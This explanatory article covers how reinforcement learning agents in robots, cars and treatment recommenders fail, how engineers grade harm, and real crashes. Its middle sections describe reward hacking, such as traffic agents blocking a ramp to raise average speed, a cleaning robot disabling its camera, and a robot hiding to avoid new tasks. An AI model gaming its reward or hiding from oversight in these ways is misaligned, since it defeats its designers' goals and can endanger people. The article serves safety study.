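# Reinforcement learning agents in robotics, self-driving and patient treatment: which safety failures cause severe harm

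## How agents are trained in simulation and how engineers grade harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical score. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores. The U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists game playing, robotic control and the operation of autonomous systems among the method's notable applications. Medical researchers have also used it to choose treatments.

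In robotics, driving and medicine, a poor decision can injure or kill someone, but agents seldom make their early mistakes in the real world. Most learn in a computer simulation or from records of past human decisions, where a crash or an overdose is represented by a number. Engineers who assess the safety of cars and medical devices describe harm differently, starting with how badly a person could get hurt.

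### State, action, reward and policy

A walking robot in a simulator makes a convenient example. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, a 2021 paper, uses the "ant", a four-legged machine that has to move forward in a maze. At each time step the agent observes the state, which includes the position and speed of the robot's body and joints. It then chooses an action, here a set of torques for the motors. The simulator computes where the robot ends up and returns the new state together with a reward. For the ant, the reward for one step is

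forward speed − ½ × (size of the torques)² − 1/2000 × (size of the contact forces)² + 1

The two deductions discourage wasted effort and hard contact, and the final 1 is a bonus for each step the robot stays upright.

The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observed state into an action. Before training, the ant's policy moves its legs roughly at random. The training algorithm runs this policy through many episodes (attempts from start to finish) and adjusts the network so that actions with better consequences become more likely.

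Those consequences may come late. A long stride can earn speed now and cause a fall a second later, so the agent has to maximise a sum over the future:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the formula is equivalent to an episode that continues after each step with probability γ, so the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps here. Because chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum, which is its average over all the ways an episode could go.

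When the ant topples, the episode ends and the robot earns no more reward. Standing still would have earned it about 1 per step, or roughly 100 in discounted total, so a fall loses at least that much. This lost reward is the only penalty apart from the small deduction for contact. Its size depends on what the robot could still have earned, so it would be the same if the robot had fallen on a person.

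### A limit on unsafe events

Researchers who want to treat safety separately from performance add a second number, the cost, and cap it. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action). Writing π for the policy, the problem becomes:

maximise J(π), the expected sum of rewards, subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the expected sum of costs

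*SGPC* (2026), a paper on training methods of this kind, calls d the cost limit. Designers choose both this limit and which events carry a cost.

The ant incurs a cost of 1 for each step its body is within 1.8 units of a maze wall, and a cost of 1 when it topples over. Suppose the limit d is 10 per episode and costs add up without discounting. A policy that walks close to a wall for eleven steps per episode breaks the limit, but one that avoids the walls and topples in every episode incurs a cost of only 1 and satisfies it. The agent may still learn to stay upright because toppling loses reward, but the safety limit doesn't require it to.

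Averaging weakens the guarantee further. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cautions that an industrial process meant to stay below a maximum temperature may still overheat in some episodes, as long as the average over many episodes stays below the threshold. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single actions can also be unsafe while the average stays within its limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions the remedy of replacing the average with a measure such as conditional value at risk, the mean over the worst few percent of outcomes. This helps with rare episodes that contain many unsafe steps, but it cannot pick out a rare episode with one fatal step if that step is assigned a cost of 1 like any other unsafe step.

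Benchmarks, the shared tasks on which researchers compare their methods, commonly use a cost of 0 or 1. In the speed-limited tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used collection, the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes tasks from the same collection in which the cost is 1 for each collision with an obstacle and for each moment above half the top speed that an agent had reached after ten million training steps. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), has a binary cost for hitting a solid obstacle, speeding, touching the ground with a forbidden limb and leaving the permitted area. Some of its other costs grow as the agent goes deeper into a forbidden region or rises further above a height limit, but these distances are at best a loose proxy for injury.

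A binary cost records that an event on the designer's list happened, and at which step. It does not record the speed of the impact, the object or person struck, or any injury. The listed events may have little to do with harm to people. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) gives the example of a picking robot that bruises tomatoes, which counts as unsafe even though it harms neither the robot nor anyone nearby. A policy with fifty violations may therefore be less dangerous than a policy with one. Designers could weight the reward by the injury a collision would cause, but the benchmark costs above do not account for how severe an injury would be.

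### What a simulator spares and what it leaves out

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. A physical robot making twenty decisions a second would have to walk nonstop for almost six days to make ten million of them, and it would spend much of the early period falling over. A simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, with no hardware to break. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, where it could explore on a large scale without risking real crashes. However, that agent was also used in the simulator, while one that drives a car on a road has to work outside it.

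After a crash, a simulator usually resets by ending the episode and drawing a new starting state, with the robot upright and undamaged. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, treat the starting states and the rule for ending an episode as part of the task that designers specify, separate from the physics of the environment. The distinction matters because a reset has no physical equivalent. A real robot that has fallen on someone is still lying there at the next time step, and its next actions may worsen the injury. If a crash ends the episode, the policy also gets no practice in what to do after one.

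The physics also differs, because a simulator computes the next state from a hand-written model of masses, friction and contact that is always simpler than the world. Luo and colleagues mention that friction and the look of surfaces can change while the task stays the same. A simulator can also supply the ant's exact position, whereas a physical robot has to infer its position from noisy sensors. People, such as pedestrians and patients, are even harder to model because they react to what the agent does.

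Any such difference between training and use is a distribution shift, and even a small one can make an agent fail. Luo and colleagues describe agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark that fail badly after minor changes to the environment. The National Academies describe a racing drone, controlled by a learned policy, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the course slightly, human champions beat the drones easily. Because the change was to the racetrack, this is evidence of how narrowly the policy had learned, but it does not show how large the gap between a simulator and the real world usually is.

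### Learning from records

Engineers could also train the ant without running a simulator, using recordings of another controller walking it through the maze. This is called offline reinforcement learning. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem. The algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded episodes, each a list of states, actions, rewards and costs. Without trying any actions itself, it has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under the limit.

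Medical agents usually learn this way, because no simulator accurately reproduces a sick patient and nobody may test random doses on real patients. Gazi and colleagues note more generally that the risk of harming a person limits how far an agent can explore. For a drug-dosing agent, the recorded state might be a patient's blood pressure and laboratory values, the action the dose that a doctor gave, and the reward a sign of recovery or survival to discharge. Some agents do learn during use, where a wrong action does little damage. In several recent clinical trials, agents have learned this way to personalise support for people's health in daily life, for instance by choosing when to send a message to a phone.

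Training on past patient records harms no new patients, but the records show only the results of treatments that doctors chose. If doctors never gave a certain drug at a high dose to patients with failing kidneys, the data contain no outcome for that combination, and the algorithm has to extrapolate from other patients or other doses. The same gap affects off-policy evaluation, in which researchers use the records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. The estimate is weakest where the policy differs most from what doctors did.

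### Hazard, probability and severity

In safety engineering, the National Academies define harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By this definition, a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor accident can carry comparable risk, and an engineer can lower the risk by making the event rarer or less harmful. When every unsafe event has a cost of 1, as in the cost constraint on the previous pages, expected cost measures how often unsafe events occur but treats them all as equally severe.

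A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car on course to hit a pedestrian. In Safety-Gymnasium, however, "hazards" are areas of the floor that the robot should not enter. Safety standards also define the word differently. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compares six of them for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The American military standard includes any condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, while the car standard ISO 26262 includes only sources of harm that arise from malfunction, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

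The narrower definition of hazard fits a learned policy awkwardly, because a policy can fail without malfunctioning the way a braking computer does when it loses power. If a policy drives exactly as it was trained to but meets a situation unlike any in its training, it may have no fault that an engineer could find. According to the National Academies, a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. The broader definition is more useful for reinforcement learning because it includes both malfunctions and failures of this second kind.

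### The car standard: S0 to S3

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. One is severity, which runs from S0 to S3. Engineers can assign the severity classes using the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which medical researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximum). *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), another study for NHTSA, reproduces the standard's tables.

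| Class | Injuries | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Less than 10% probability of any injury (AIS 1–6) |
| S1 | Light and moderate | More than 10% probability of AIS 1–6 |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | More than 10% probability of AIS 3–6 |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | More than 10% probability of AIS 5–6 |

Engineers assign a hazard to the highest class whose threshold it meets. A type of crash that leaves one victim in eight with critical injuries belongs in S3, so an S3 rating does not mean that someone will die.

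Exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It does not include the probability of the failure itself. Controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), rates whether the driver or others nearby could react in time to prevent the harm.

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. The levels run from A to D, the strictest. A rating of "QM", below A, means ordinary quality management is enough. For classes from S1, E1 and C1 upwards, the published table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An engineer repeats this for every driving situation and keeps the strictest level.

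A potentially fatal hazard may therefore get a low rating. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a car exiting a highway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on. The front radar may not handle the curve, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead. Severity is S3, the highest level, but exposure is only E2, and the standard's examples put controllability at C0 or C1 because the driver can brake. The hazard is therefore rated QM, the lowest rating. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has shown drivers to be that reliable, and argues that without valid statistics, the most conservative approach is to rate hazards by severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does.

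Removing the driver changes the rating. Brewer and colleagues assigned C3 to all cars at the two highest levels of automation because such cars may have no steering wheel or pedals and the standard gives no clear guidance for them. Changing C1 to C3 raises the rating of the same collision on the same ramp from QM to B, although the crash is no worse. Their tables predate the December 2018 edition of this part of the ISO standard, *Road vehicles*, which ISO now lists for revision.

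### The medical standard: A to C

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, grades software on a single scale of three classes. In a simplified version from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, class A means no injury is possible, class B means no serious injury is possible, and class C means death or serious injury is possible. Software that the manufacturer has not classified counts as class C. A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment.

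*Medical device software* (2015), an amendment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), made the classification depend on risk. According to the text quoted in the Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, software belongs to class B or C only if it can contribute to a hazardous situation whose risk remains unacceptable after risk controls outside the software are applied. A dosing program that could order a lethal dose may therefore avoid class C if a separate safeguard, such as a pump with a hard maximum, reliably stops the dose. If a manufacturer relies on a doctor's check instead, the class depends on how often doctors catch the error.

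Serious injury and death correspond roughly to S2 and S3 on the car scale and to class C on the medical scale, which does not separate permanent injury from death. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft second edition of the medical standard replaces the three classes with two levels and combines B and C, so a minor injury and a fatal one would require the same development process. The second edition was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). For robots that work beside people, engineers can measure harm more directly, using limits on the force and pressure of contact.

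Researchers disagree about which failures rank highest on such scales. Some expect failures seen in simulation to carry over and become severe once real bodies are involved. Others trace severe harm mainly to the system around the agent, including its sensors, operators and response after something goes wrong. Many robot engineers trust limits outside the policy, which could cap the harm whatever the policy does. Some would judge an agent by whether it injures fewer people than the drivers or doctors it replaces.

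## The view that failures seen in simulation become severe outside it

Researchers have mostly observed side effects, reward errors and unsafe exploration in games and simulators, where nobody gets hurt. On one view, the same failures will appear outside the simulator and do more damage, because the agent will control motors, brakes or drug doses. This is true only if the failures come from the way agents learn, and so persist outside the simulator, and if mistakes that only lowered a score in simulation can injure people in the new setting.

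### Shared causes and rising stakes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues stated the best-known version of this view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Some accidents happen because the reward differs from what the designers want, a problem called reward misspecification. Amodei and colleagues call one form of this negative side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such event in advance. Another form is reward hacking,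 in which the agent finds an easy way to earn reward that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot rewarded when it sees no mess, for instance, might disable its own camera.

An agent can also do harm when its reward is correct. While learning, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. A cleaning robot benefits from trying new ways to mop, but putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is dangerous. After training, the robot may face a distribution shift, where conditions differ from those it was trained in. For example, harsh cleaning materials it learned to use on factory floors could do harm in an office. Amodei and colleagues warn that learned systems often remain confident in such conditions, so the failure may come without warning. They also discuss scalable oversight, the problem of training an agent when it is impractical to check its work properly very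 often. Between checks, the agent relies on a guess at the reward, and a wrong guess has the same effect as a misspecified reward.

All of these causes apply both in simulation and outside it. An agent exploits a gap in its reward because training favoured whatever scored well, and the same training produces policies for physical machines. Outside the simulator, however, the agent's actions can do more damage. An agent exploring in an Atari game loses some points, while a robot helicopter that explores in the same way may hit the ground. Amodei and colleagues argue that systems that only give recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, whereas those that directly control something like an industrial process can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. They say that growing autonomy could worsen every problem on their list, as could the spread of reinforcement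 learning and the increasing complexity of agents and their surroundings.

The argument explains how severe accidents could happen, but its examples are mostly imaginary. It therefore gives little idea of how often agents would fail in these ways, or whether better agents would fail less.

### More capable agents in simulated traffic and glucose control

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit reward errors more. They built four simulated environments, including highway traffic and blood glucose control, and wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored its behaviour with a separate "true" reward that the agent never saw. They varied capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, and how noisy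 its observations were.

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of several automated cars, which share a highway with human drivers as traffic merges from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but one proxy rewards the average speed of all vehicles. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and 5 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and all 25 cars slow to 15 metres per second, the average is 15. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars keep moving at 25, the average is 20, even though the five ramp cars never arrive. In the experiment, agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, while agents with larger networks learned to block the ramp.

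For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly and behaviour changed qualitatively once capability passed some threshold. Testing only the weaker agents would not have revealed the problem. If a robot or car behaved this way, upgrading its policy could make it dangerous even though every earlier version had passed its tests.

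These experiments did not measure severe harm, though. Blocking a ramp causes delay. In the glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so the faulty reward left out cost rather than health. Behaviour in that simulator also showed no sudden change. The researchers chose the faulty rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers get rewards wrong.

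*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the simulators but reverses the glucose problem, so that the true reward prioritizes the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes low treatment costs. An agent trained on the proxy sacrifices health to save money, which is much closer to a failure that could injure a patient.

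They then tried to repair the faulty rewards. Their method compares episodes from the agent with episodes from a reference policy, records which of each pair is better, and learns a correction g, so that the new reward is

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

After a few rounds, agents trained on the repaired rewards did better than the reference policy in every environment. But with much longer training on the repaired glucose reward, performance eventually got worse. This fits the earlier finding that more optimisation can expose errors that were harmless in a weaker agent. The test was also favourable, because the comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward rather than from doctors, who may disagree or overlook a problem.

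Researchers still use these simulators in 2026. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes the merging task, whose true reward encourages short journeys and gentle acceleration. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the glucose task, where an episode that ends early represents the patient's death. Such work can show that a reward error leads an agent to act against its designers' wishes, but the effect of a comparable error on people depends on the machine or treatment the agent controls.

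### The same failures in a robot, a car and a clinic

The table below applies the four kinds of failure to physical and medical agents. Some robot examples follow *Social Impact*, a section of the online textbook at artint.info that restates the 2016 list for a delivery robot. Most of the other entries are illustrations. The last column gives the worst plausible harm, however unlikely.

| Failure | Robot | Car | Treatment recommender | Worst plausible harm |
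|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Rewarded only for speed, it runs into whatever is in its way | Rewarded for progress, it passes cyclists too closely | Rewarded for normal blood pressure, it recommends so much fluid that the lungs fill | Robot: broken bones. Car: death. Patient: death |
| Reward hacking | It hides so that nobody can give it new tasks | It blocks a ramp to raise the average speed | It recommends too little insulin because treatment costs money | Robot: a missed delivery. Car: a fatal rear-end crash. Patient: death from very high glucose |
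| Unsafe exploration | It tries a fast arm movement with a person in reach | It tries a smaller gap in oncoming traffic | It tries an unusually high dose | Robot: a fatal head injury. Car: several deaths. Patient: death from overdose |
| Distribution shift | It pushes on a support that was rigid in the simulator and gives way in reality | It brakes on a wet road as if the road were dry | It doses a patient who is far more sensitive to insulin than those in training | Robot: crushing by a falling load. Car: death of a pedestrian. Patient: coma or death |

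Every row of the table includes death as a possible harm, so the kind of failure alone is a poor guide to how severe the harm could be. A delivery robot that hacks its reward by hiding is a nuisance, but the same kind of failure in a system that recommends insulin doses could kill a patient. Four features of the situation explain most of the difference in severity.

The first is the energy or dose that the agent controls. A moving body's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour carries about 145,000 joules, while a 30-kilogram delivery robot at walking pace carries about 30. A drug's dose matters in a similar way. In the glucose simulator that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the agent's action is a single number between 0 and 1. If such an agent ran a real pump, the amount of insulin delivered at 1 would limit the harm one bad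 decision could do.

Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. Amodei and colleagues discuss methods that keep an exploring agent in situations it can recover from. A patient can usually reverse mildly low blood glucose by eating some sugar, but glucose that stays extremely low for long enough may permanently damage the brain.

Even a simple choice by an agent can expose many people to harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts power to a million houses. The agent can only press it or leave it alone, so its influence would be tiny by a measure of how precisely it controls its surroundings. Similarly, if ten thousand cars run the same policy, they share its reward error, and each may make the same mistake in the same situation. The severity and exposure ratings in the car standard don't count how many copies of a policy are in use.

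The last feature is the time left to intervene. A quadcopter high above the ground can explore fairly safely, as Amodei and colleagues point out, because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. If a driver needs a second and a half to react, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 21 metres before the driver touches the brake. Drugs usually act more slowly, which gives a nurse or doctor a chance to notice a bad dose. The delay can also hide an error, because an agent may recommend more insulin before the previous dose has taken full effect, and the doses then add up.

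These features interact. A powerful machine may do little harm if someone can stop it in time, and a small overdose may become fatal if it is repeated for days without anyone noticing. A doctor's review of a recommender's advice adds further protection.

### Exploration has mostly moved into simulators

Unsafe exploration would be the most alarming failure in the table if agents learned to drive by trial and error on public roads. An exploring agent may choose actions at random, and in traffic even a few random steering commands could kill someone. In practice, engineers keep most exploration away from people. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that train or test driving agents in CARLA, an open-source simulator. More than 80 percent of these studies use model-free methods, which learn without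 a model of how the world works and often need a great deal of experience. A simulator can supply that experience safely. In medicine, training on past records removes exploration altogether.

Amodei and colleagues recommended simulated exploration in 2016, but they expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary. Robots still learn partly this way. *SLAC* (2025) describes a method for mobile robots that handle objects. The robot first practises in a simple, inaccurate simulator, where it can learn which surfaces are within reach, which contacts are possible and which regions are unsafe. It then learns the actual task on real hardware, using the movements it acquired in simulation. Training the whole policy in simulation and transferring it directly requires a very accurate simulator, which takes a lot of time to build. Pre-training should reduce the number of dangerous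 movements that a real robot tries, though it leaves some trial and error on the hardware.

Exploration on patients is rarer and usually less dangerous. In the health-support trials mentioned earlier, the agents only make choices such as when to message someone's phone. Gazi and colleagues say that poor delivery can lead people to abandon the intervention completely, for instance by removing the app. That is a real harm, but far less serious than an overdose. What counts as exploration is less clear for cars. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) mostly blame accidents on the organisations and people around the technology, but they also regard testing on public roads as exploration that puts lives at risk.

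Confining exploration to a simulator makes its failures almost harmless, but it also removes a source of information. A robot that trains on a real floor can learn that it is slippery by slipping, while one trained in simulation may not find out until it is working among people. The failure then occurs during use and counts as distribution shift. Gaps in the patient records used for training have the same effect. The view of Amodei and colleagues therefore depends heavily on how well policies cope with conditions missing from their training.

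### New patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports a test of this in simulated diabetes care. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient, who may not follow the advice. The researchers trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using one simulated patient from each of nine groups defined by age and type of diabetes. They then tested the policies on other simulated patients, who absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

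The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For seven of the eight algorithms, average time in range fell from 83–89 percent on the training patients to 74–78 percent on new ones. The typical loss of about 10 percentage points means 2.4 more hours a day outside the range. The eighth algorithm scored under 40 percent on both groups.

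The researchers' safety targets were more than 80 percent time in range and an average score below 5 on a risk index. The averages for all seven of the better algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on new patients.

The drop may be a different size in other settings. The researchers trained on a single patient per group because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. This is a severe test, and an agent trained on many patients might do better. The results also come entirely from a simulator, so they show a failure to transfer between simulated patients, and a real patient could differ in ways that no simulated patient does.

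It is also hard to read severity from these averages. The risk index for a glucose level G is

risk = 10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

The formula gives zero risk at a glucose level of about 112, and the risk rises faster below that level than above it. Readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22, although 250 is more than twice as far from 112. A reading of 20, at which a patient may have a seizure or lose consciousness, scores about 100. However, researchers average the index over the whole test, which lasted seven simulated days, so one hour at 20 would add only about 0.6 to the average. The seven algorithms' averages rose by 1.6 to 2.8 on new patients. A rise of that size could come from many hours of mildly poor control or from a few hours at life-threatening levels.

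Kwon and colleagues note that an engineer can usually observe a change in a robot, such as its size, but a patient's sensitivity to insulin is hidden. The agent has to infer it from how glucose responds to earlier doses, so its early recommendations may carry the most risk. Gazi and colleagues add that people in a new deployment may differ substantially from those in an earlier one, even when there is plenty of earlier data, and that digital health technology can change within a few years.

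### New objects and roads

Even a small difference between a simulation and the real scene can make a robot fail. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) presents a toolkit for building simulations of real scenes, and its tests included a robot that wiped a bar with a sponge. The simulation treated the bar's supports as fixed. On the real robot, one wiping motion pushed a support out of place, and the sponge lost contact. An AI coding agent then revised the simulation so that the bar and its supports could move.

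The failure did no reported harm, because the robot was only wiping a bar with a sponge. If a stronger robot were trained under the same assumption about a shelf of glass bottles, someone standing nearby could be badly cut. The experiment also shows how developers usually correct a simulator. They wait for a failure in the real world and then add what was missing. That works well when failures do little harm, but it is a poor way to find a self-driving car's failures, because one of them could be hitting a pedestrian.

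Driving simulators can make a policy look safer than it is for similar reasons. Delavari and colleagues list transfer from simulation to reality and the lack of safety guarantees among the field's persistent challenges. Studies in CARLA commonly report collision rate, lane deviation and the share of trips completed. A low collision rate shows that the policy keeps enough distance in the simulator, where conditions can be easier than on real roads. For example, CARLA can supply the exact positions of surrounding objects, so a policy that relies on them never faces a pedestrian whom its sensors detect late.

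Friction can have the same effect. A car travelling at speed v takes a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop once it brakes, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a policy trains in a simulator with a coefficient of 0.8, typical of a dry road, and learns to start braking 15 metres from a pedestrian when driving at 50 kilometres per hour. In the simulator, the car stops after about 12 metres, with almost 3 metres to spare. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, it would need nearly 20 metres and would hit the pedestrian at about 24 kilometres per hour.

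CARLA models wheel friction, so researchers can also train on slippery roads, but they have to think of doing so and choose realistic values. A wide safety margin in the simulator doesn't guarantee a milder crash outside it. At 100 kilometres per hour, a policy that starts braking 60 metres from the pedestrian stops with 11 metres to spare on the simulated dry road, but on the wet road the car would hit the pedestrian at about 49 kilometres per hour, twice the speed of the other impact.

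## The view that severe harm comes from the system around the agent, tested on self-driving cars

The braking example has only a policy, a road and a pedestrian. A real car on that wet road would also have sensors, perhaps a separate emergency brake, and a person at the wheel or at a remote desk, and a company would have judged it ready for rain. According to a second view of severe harm, this surrounding system matters more than the policy, and a wrong action leads to a death because nobody was watching, the backup was off or the company skipped a check.

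### Real accidents and the 2016 list

Raji and Dobbe looked for real events that fitted three problems from the list by Amodei and colleagues: unsafe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight. They concluded that investigators hardly ever trace such failures to a technical malfunction alone. More often, the failures come from poor interaction between the technology, its users and other people it affects.

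Raji and Dobbe give two road deaths as examples of unsafe exploration. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on the software, because Tesla's system had failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky and Uber's had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public. Everyone should have expected the software to fail, so the more serious fault was the lack of protection when it did.

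In Williston, the car did not slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brake. Some AI safety researchers study "safe interruptibility", the ability of a person to stop an agent. The Tesla's driver could have braked at any time, but he was not ready to do so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that he relied too much on the automation and that Tesla's method of checking his attention, which monitored how he handled the steering wheel, was ineffective.

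The other two cases did no physical harm. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit over the privacy of Netflix users' viewing records. For scalable oversight, they describe a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. The developers could not get patient records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson's lung cancer advice did not change. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

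Raji and Dobbe ask safety researchers to study mistakes in ordinary engineering work such as integration and maintenance, check their theories against real cases, and consult the people a system affects. This advice is reasonable, but they chose a handful of cases to match a list. The cases show that the system around an agent can turn an error into a death, but not how often that system is the main problem.

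### A method for finding failures of control

Engineers can also look for such problems before an accident by using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, start from parts that may break and work out the consequences. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something gives a harmful command or omits a necessary one, and nothing else in the system corrects the mistake. For example, a working brake can contribute to a crash if the command to use it comes a second late.

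In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. The table shows the method's five steps and what they did at each.

| Step | Ordinary STPA | The drone study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | List the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them | Losses: death or injury, property damage, a damaged drone, a failed mission. Hazards: flying too close to an obstacle, missing the destination, failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre |
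| 2. Model the control structure | Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, with commands and feedback | Divide the flight into three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, descent and landing |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | Ask when a command would be dangerous if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or the wrong length | The drone does not avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late or reacts too weakly |
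| 4. Identify loss scenarios | Work out why each unsafe action might occur | Fly the drone in the simulator with wind and different obstacles |
| 5. Derive safety requirements | Set limits that prevent the unsafe actions | Restrict flights to light wind, or retrain the policy |

Conventional flight software has separate modules for sensing, planning and motor control, and an engineer can inspect each one. A neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no obstacle-avoidance module to inspect, so Senczyszyn and colleagues had to change the second step. They trained the learned policy on the whole mission and tested it one subtask at a time.

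The change also narrows the method, which was designed for whole systems, to a policy on its own. A control diagram can include the operator who watches the drone and the manager who decides whether it flies in bad weather, but the drone study includes neither.

### A delivery drone in the wind

The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, and has to carry a package through a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, but it must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the package within 0.5 metres of the target. After 20 million training steps, the researchers tested how well it avoided obstacles. The drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point the same distance away on the other side.

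They then added perturbations, or deliberate changes to the conditions. Their method allows for noisy sensors, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles, but the published tests cover wind and the arrangement of trees.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees close together and no wind, the drone succeeded on 90 percent of flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most of the failures to how strongly the drone turned to avoid obstacles. It turned too weakly near the cluster of trees, and in a wind of 9 metres per second its corrections were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong.

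The success rate hid another problem. With one tree and no wind, all 20 flights succeeded, yet the drone still came closer to the tree than the rules allowed. The researchers scored this separately with a formula for flights inside the limit:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance to the obstacle) / 0.25

The penalty is −2.5 at 12.5 centimetres and −5 at contact. These penalties would be the same for a branch and a person's face.

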